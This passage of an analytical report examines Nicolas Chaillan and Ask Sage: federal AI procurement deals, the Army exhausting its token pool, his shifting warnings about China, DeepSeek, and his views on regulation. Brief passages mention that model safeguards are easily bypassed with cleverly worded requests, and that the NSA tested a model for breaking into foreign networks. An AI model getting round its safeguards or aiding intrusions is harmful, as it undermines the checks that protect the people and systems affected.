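Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University and has nothing to sell, shares his worry. She argued in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that the problem is habit more than technology, because employees build projects and routines around a chatbot and most find it too much trouble to move them. She also said that the FAR warns about below-cost entry prices, and that agencies would lose their bargaining power by the time of renewal. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted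 to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. That is a reasonable defense of a trial year, but only if agencies can leave afterward.

GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings for roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. It did not explain the calculation in its announcement. If GSA compared the $1 price with full commercial prices, it counted savings on many licenses that agencies would never have bought.

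The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 is probably better evidence for flexible buying than the renewals. This is an inference from events, not an argument Chaillan is known to have made. The Pentagon ordered Claude out of national security systems, yet by October GSA was expanding its own agreement with Anthropic. One agency may therefore need to drop a supplier that another wants to keep. Software that works with several models makes this easier, though instructions that work well with one model may need rewriting for the next.

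Chaillan's own remedy, Ask Sage, carries a similar risk. He told Breaking Defense that "you don't want to put all your eggs in one basket", but Ask Sage customers keep their documents, permissions and custom tools in one platform. An agency that wanted to leave could face the same work he warned about with ChatGPT.

### The Army runs out of tokens

Ask Sage sells its service in tokens, and in 2026 the Army ran out of them. Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* (2026) quotes a Wired report on an email to staff at the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command, a research and engineering organization. According to the email, the Army's chief information officer had announced unlimited tokens in May, but the pool was empty by mid-June and the limits had to return. It was unclear whether the Army would renew the pool after 1 October.

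Wired reported that employees got at least 200,000 tokens a month, which is about 740,000 characters, the length of a long novel. Anyone who used these up automatically got more, and people who rarely used the tool got emails encouraging them to use it more. Wired also reported that the Army had 100 million tokens through an annual "enterprise pack". Suhy, in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*, took this as the total for the year. A person using 200,000 tokens a month would use 2.4 million a year, so 100 million would serve about 42 people.

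That is implausibly few for the Army, and the figure seems to be a misunderstanding. Ask Sage's listing on AWS Marketplace offers an annual pack with 100 million tokens *per month* for questions and answers, and another 100 million per month for uploads. Such a pack would serve 500 people. The Army Workspace already had about 19,000 users in June 2025. They would need 38 packs, so the Army probably had several packs or a larger contract. TechRadar wrote in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026) that one pack was enough for 200,000 tokens per employee per month, which cannot be right on either reading.

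The basic allowance was not very expensive. Another AWS listing priced 200 million tokens a month at $99,000 a year. That would give 1,000 people 200,000 tokens a month each, for $99 per person per year. At that rate, 19,000 users would cost about $1.9 million a year, well within the Army contract's $49 million ceiling. The Army's mistake was to promise unlimited use of something it had bought in a fixed quantity, and then to urge people to use more of it. Nothing published suggests that Chaillan, who had left BigBear.ai by then, had any part in that promise.

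Suhy, the technology chief of another contractor, compared tokens to fuel and ammunition, which the military rations by importance. When the shared pool of tokens ran out, the limits applied equally to someone tidying slides and someone working on a weapons program. He suggested reserving tokens for urgent work and using cheaper models for simple tasks. Ask Sage's pricing gives customers little reason to switch models for simple tasks, because a token costs the same whichever model they choose.

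Under the new OneGov deals, agencies pay for whatever they use, so they cannot run out in the same way, but they may get an unexpected bill. According to Wilkinson, the research firm Gartner warned that vendors do not clearly explain how they count tokens, and Tracy Woo, an analyst at its competitor Forrester, said a small group of heavy users can cause much of the cost. A flat fee is the easiest to budget for, and the vendor covers the cost of heavy use until the contract ends. That suits an agency that doesn't yet know how much its staff will use the tool, provided it has agreed on the renewal price in advance.

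BigBear.ai has since moved away from selling only bundled tokens. According to ExecutiveBiz, it expected to offer its platform-only license around the third quarter of 2026 to customers with their own separate installation. Customers who prefer a single supplier can keep the token plan. The new option resembles USAi's split between a platform fee and usage costs. It might let an agency use discounted models from the OneGov program that Chaillan had tried to stop. The agency would have two contracts and could still face a large usage bill, but it could renegotiate model prices without replacing the platform.

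## How did his warning about China carry over to generative AI, and does it hold up?

In 2021 Chaillan warned that the United States was on course to lose to China. After he founded Ask Sage, he repeated the warning to criticize particular decisions, such as the Space Force's pause on chatbots. By late 2026 American models were some months ahead of Chinese ones, but very little is known about how much either country's military benefits from them.

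### The 2021 warning

China was a minor theme of the letter in which Chaillan resigned on 2 September 2021. He wrote that one of his main reasons was the lack of money for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors of every military service in one network. The Joint Staff had asked him to help deliver a first working version within four months, then told him the next year's budget had no funding for it. Nextgov's *Air Force's First Software Chief Steps Down* (2021) reports that his own office had no funding either. He mentioned China when writing about his children, who he feared would have no chance in 20 years against a country with a "drastic advantage of population" unless Americans were smarter and more agile. The passage, which Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted, does not mention AI.

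A month later he went much further. He told the Financial Times, "We have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years," and said it was "already a done deal", as Faulconbridge reported in *Pentagon Ex-Software Chief Claims China Has Already Won AI Battle* (2021). He blamed slow innovation, long debates about AI ethics, and the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the Pentagon. He said Chinese companies had to work with their government.

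He soon took part of this back. "I never said we lost," he wrote on LinkedIn, according to Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021). He said he meant that the United States would have no chance in 15 years if it did not wake up, though he still thought China was already ahead in AI and cyber. The Washington Times (2021) published a similar statement from him on 11 October. This conditional version fits his resignation letter better, but his earlier comment to the Financial Times that "it is already over in my opinion" is hard to read as conditional.

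The most useful reply came from Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In Government Executive's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* (2021), Groen conceded that China had a massive advantage in data on its own citizens, but said this was not an advantage on the battlefield. He thought no other military could match American innovation in the tactical use of AI. Groen was defending his own organization, and neither he nor Chaillan gave measurements. Groen also agreed that the Pentagon's culture had to change.

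Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021) that the United States had the best AI technology, counting the government and its industrial partners together. His response did not address part of Chaillan's complaint, that the companies' technology did not reach the military.

### The same warning, against smaller targets

In his September 2023 email about the Space Force pause, Chaillan wrote, "Clearly, this is going to put us years behind China," according to Stars and Stripes. Lisa Costa, who had ordered the pause, was then planning to issue new guidance within 30 days. Chaillan later told The Pair Program that the ban had lasted almost a year, a much more serious delay but still shorter than the "years" he had predicted.

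By 2025 Chaillan had stopped saying that China led in the technology itself. In Jekielek's *The DeepSeek Psyop Explained* (2025), an interview for the Epoch Times group, he said he had "always said" that the United States was doing well and the Pentagon was losing. He suggested that his French accent had caused the confusion. But in 2021 he had written that China was leading in AI "NOW", and around mid-2023 he still listed AI among the fields where America had let China take the lead. He had, however, said all along that the Pentagon could not get the best commercial technology.

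He told Jekielek that this had left the Pentagon "at least five years behind China". No military could have had a five-year lead in using language models, because ChatGPT was little more than two years old. He may have meant military AI in general, or the time the Pentagon would need to catch up, but he did not explain. His own company was also already offering Pentagon staff the latest American models, which weakens the claim.

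Chaillan's alarm rested on China's larger population and his claim that AI can let one person do the work of 50. He reasoned that China would keep its population advantage if both countries used AI, and that the United States would have almost no chance if only China did. The argument depends heavily on the size of that multiplier. He had put it at ten for software developers in 2023, and he has never published a test of it.

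Chaillan ended his June 2025 Nextgov commentary on AI.gov by writing that the government had to work with industry if it was serious about beating "global competitors like China". In 2021 he had called for faster software development and better shared services inside the government. By 2025 he was calling for the government to buy from companies, including his own. He did not explain how a chat assistant for civilian office workers would affect competition with China.

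### DeepSeek

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that alarmed American investors. Chaillan told Jekielek it was "fake news" that China had built a better model with a small investment. He said DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, had trained its model to pass public benchmarks, and had spent "a thousand times more" than the five or six million dollars it claimed, which would be at least $5 billion. He also thought OpenAI's latest models had probably cost more than DeepSeek's, which would put them above $5 billion too. He gave no source for any of these figures.

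He was more careful about the quality of DeepSeek's model. In Ask Sage's tests, it did fairly well on many questions but was worse at coding than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He also credited DeepSeek with more efficient training methods. Ask Sage kept its tests private so developers could not train for them, which is sensible but means outsiders cannot check the results.

Ask Sage also offered DeepSeek to its customers. Chaillan explained that DeepSeek's app sends what people type to servers in China, whereas anyone can download the open version and run it on their own machines. Ask Sage ran the open version in the United States because, he said, defense and intelligence staff wanted to study it safely. He described the users as researchers with clear guidelines. But Global Village Space, citing Bloomberg, reported that thousands of Pentagon employees kept using DeepSeek through Ask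 Sage after the department had blocked DeepSeek's website. Some of them were probably using it for their work rather than studying it. Running the model in America keeps the data out of China but does not make the answers reliable, and Chaillan said he would never trust them.

### Regulation and safety

He also uses China as one of his main arguments against regulating AI companies. In Forcepoint's *AI Doesn't Respect National Borders with Nicolas Chaillan*, a podcast apparently recorded in mid-2023, he called it "complete nonsense" to ask for a pause in AI development, because China would promise to slow down and then carry on. He suspected that large AI companies were calling for regulation because start-ups could not afford to comply with it. When the hosts mentioned that Britain wanted to lead the world in AI regulation, he said this would guarantee that AI companies stayed away.

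His concern for start-ups is reasonable, but security approvals also burden them in his own market. He told The Pair Program that a competitor with 15 full-time staff had spent three or four million dollars on FedRAMP High and still did not have it. He presented this as a success for Ask Sage, which had obtained the approval first, rather than as a complaint about the rules.

Chaillan accepts some limits. He told Forcepoint that governments should balance ethics with innovation, and that Europe's data protection law had done some good. He has supported a ban on TikTok since 2018, and he expects his customers to follow the terms that each model's developer sets. But in these interviews he did not name any new rule for AI developers that he would support.

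Chaillan told Jekielek he would spend about 5% of the budget on ethics and 95% on capabilities. In 2021 he had complained to The Washington Times about spending "50 to 60%" of AI funding on ethics, without saying where the figure came from. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* also favors faster adoption, but calls it a "false dichotomy" to set this against responsible use.

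When Chaillan talks about safety, he mostly means protecting data. He told Forcepoint that people can easily get around a model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests. Ask Sage therefore uses ordinary access controls, never a model, to decide who may see a file, which is good design. He was more relaxed about what the models write. "We're not the thought police," he said, and he expected false answers to become a "non-issue" in the long term.

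Chaillan did not discuss misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, or how people might lose control of advanced AI in general, in any of his three long interviews with Forcepoint, Jekielek and The Pair Program. Jekielek came close to the subject when he asked about autonomous weapons "that do what they want". Chaillan agreed that an ethical framework was needed, then gave his 5% figure. He said the military should be very cautious about putting AI on weapons but would have to do it because China would. He also said a treaty would not help because China would sign it and break it.

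Chaillan wanted humans to keep control of AI-powered weapons. But he also said that when two such weapons fight each other, the human has to let the fight begin and then "get out of the way". That leaves people with little control when a mistake could do the most harm. Ask Sage's access controls don't address this problem, because they cannot stop a system from misusing access it legitimately has.

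### Can a pause of some months cost years?

Chaillan's warning combines claims about how good each country's models are, how widely its military uses them, and how much military advantage it gains from them. Evidence about one claim does not settle the others.

The United States leads China in model quality by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares the best closed models available to the public, which are American, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

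The true gap may be larger, because developers can train their models for public benchmarks, as Chaillan said of DeepSeek. These figures fit his 2025 statements much better than his 2021 ones. His original forecast covered 15 to 20 years, so nobody can test it fully before 2036.

It is much harder to compare how the two militaries use AI. Chaillan told Jekielek that China was putting models from Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba into military networks at every level of classification, and into complex weapon systems. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes adoption as less settled. Experts in the People's Liberation Army, China's military, hope to use DeepSeek throughout their systems for surveillance, intelligence and command. Some powerful institutions support this, but others doubt that the model is useful enough. The government's power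 to make a company hand over its model therefore doesn't ensure that officers will rely on it.

The Pentagon's access to American models has improved a great deal since Chaillan's complaints. Five military branches had adopted GenAI.mil by February 2026, according to Hunterbrook. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban on the company's products, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported (2026). Officials said the model helped the agency find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and was being tested to see whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. China does not appear to have published figures on how many of its troops use such tools, so we can't tell which side uses AI more.

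Some analysts share Chaillan's view that adoption matters more than having the best model. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that adoption will decide which military wins the AI race. An expert in The Cipher Brief said that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and connects them to its command systems. A three-month lead in models could then disappear quickly. This is the best argument for Chaillan's warning, but it is a prediction and mostly about military operations. The example Chaillan gave Jekielek was of an Air Force secretary's aide who wrote a report in 15 minutes instead of hours and got home to his children. As Groen implied in his 2021 reply, an advantage of one kind does not automatically become an advantage in battle.

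The Space Force probably did lose staff time to its pause. If each of the 500 Guardians who had used Ask Sage would have done 40% more work with it, the gain that Chaillan's lead investor reported for skilled workers, the service lost the equivalent of 200 workers for as long as the pause lasted. That estimate is generous, since some of the 500 may have used the tool only occasionally. The loss would also stop growing once Guardians had a chatbot again. The pause did not slow OpenAI or Google, so Guardians would return to better models than they had left. Chaillan told Jekielek that people need about three months to learn to use these tools, so even a beginner could catch up fairly soon.

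A pause of less than a year could cause a delay of several years only if the delay kept growing after the pause ended. Chaillan argued in Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China in AI* (2021) that falling behind would "compound over time". This could happen if a pause held up slow work, such as connecting AI to weapons or classified networks, or drove away the people who knew how to do it. But Costa's memo was about putting government data into web-based tools, and neither Chaillan nor the Space Force has shown that it delayed such work.

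Everyday use can also spread quickly after a slow start, as it did in GenAI.mil's first two months. His warning that delays compound is more plausible for the Secret and Top Secret networks, which the portal still did not reach in September 2026, than for a pause on web chatbots.
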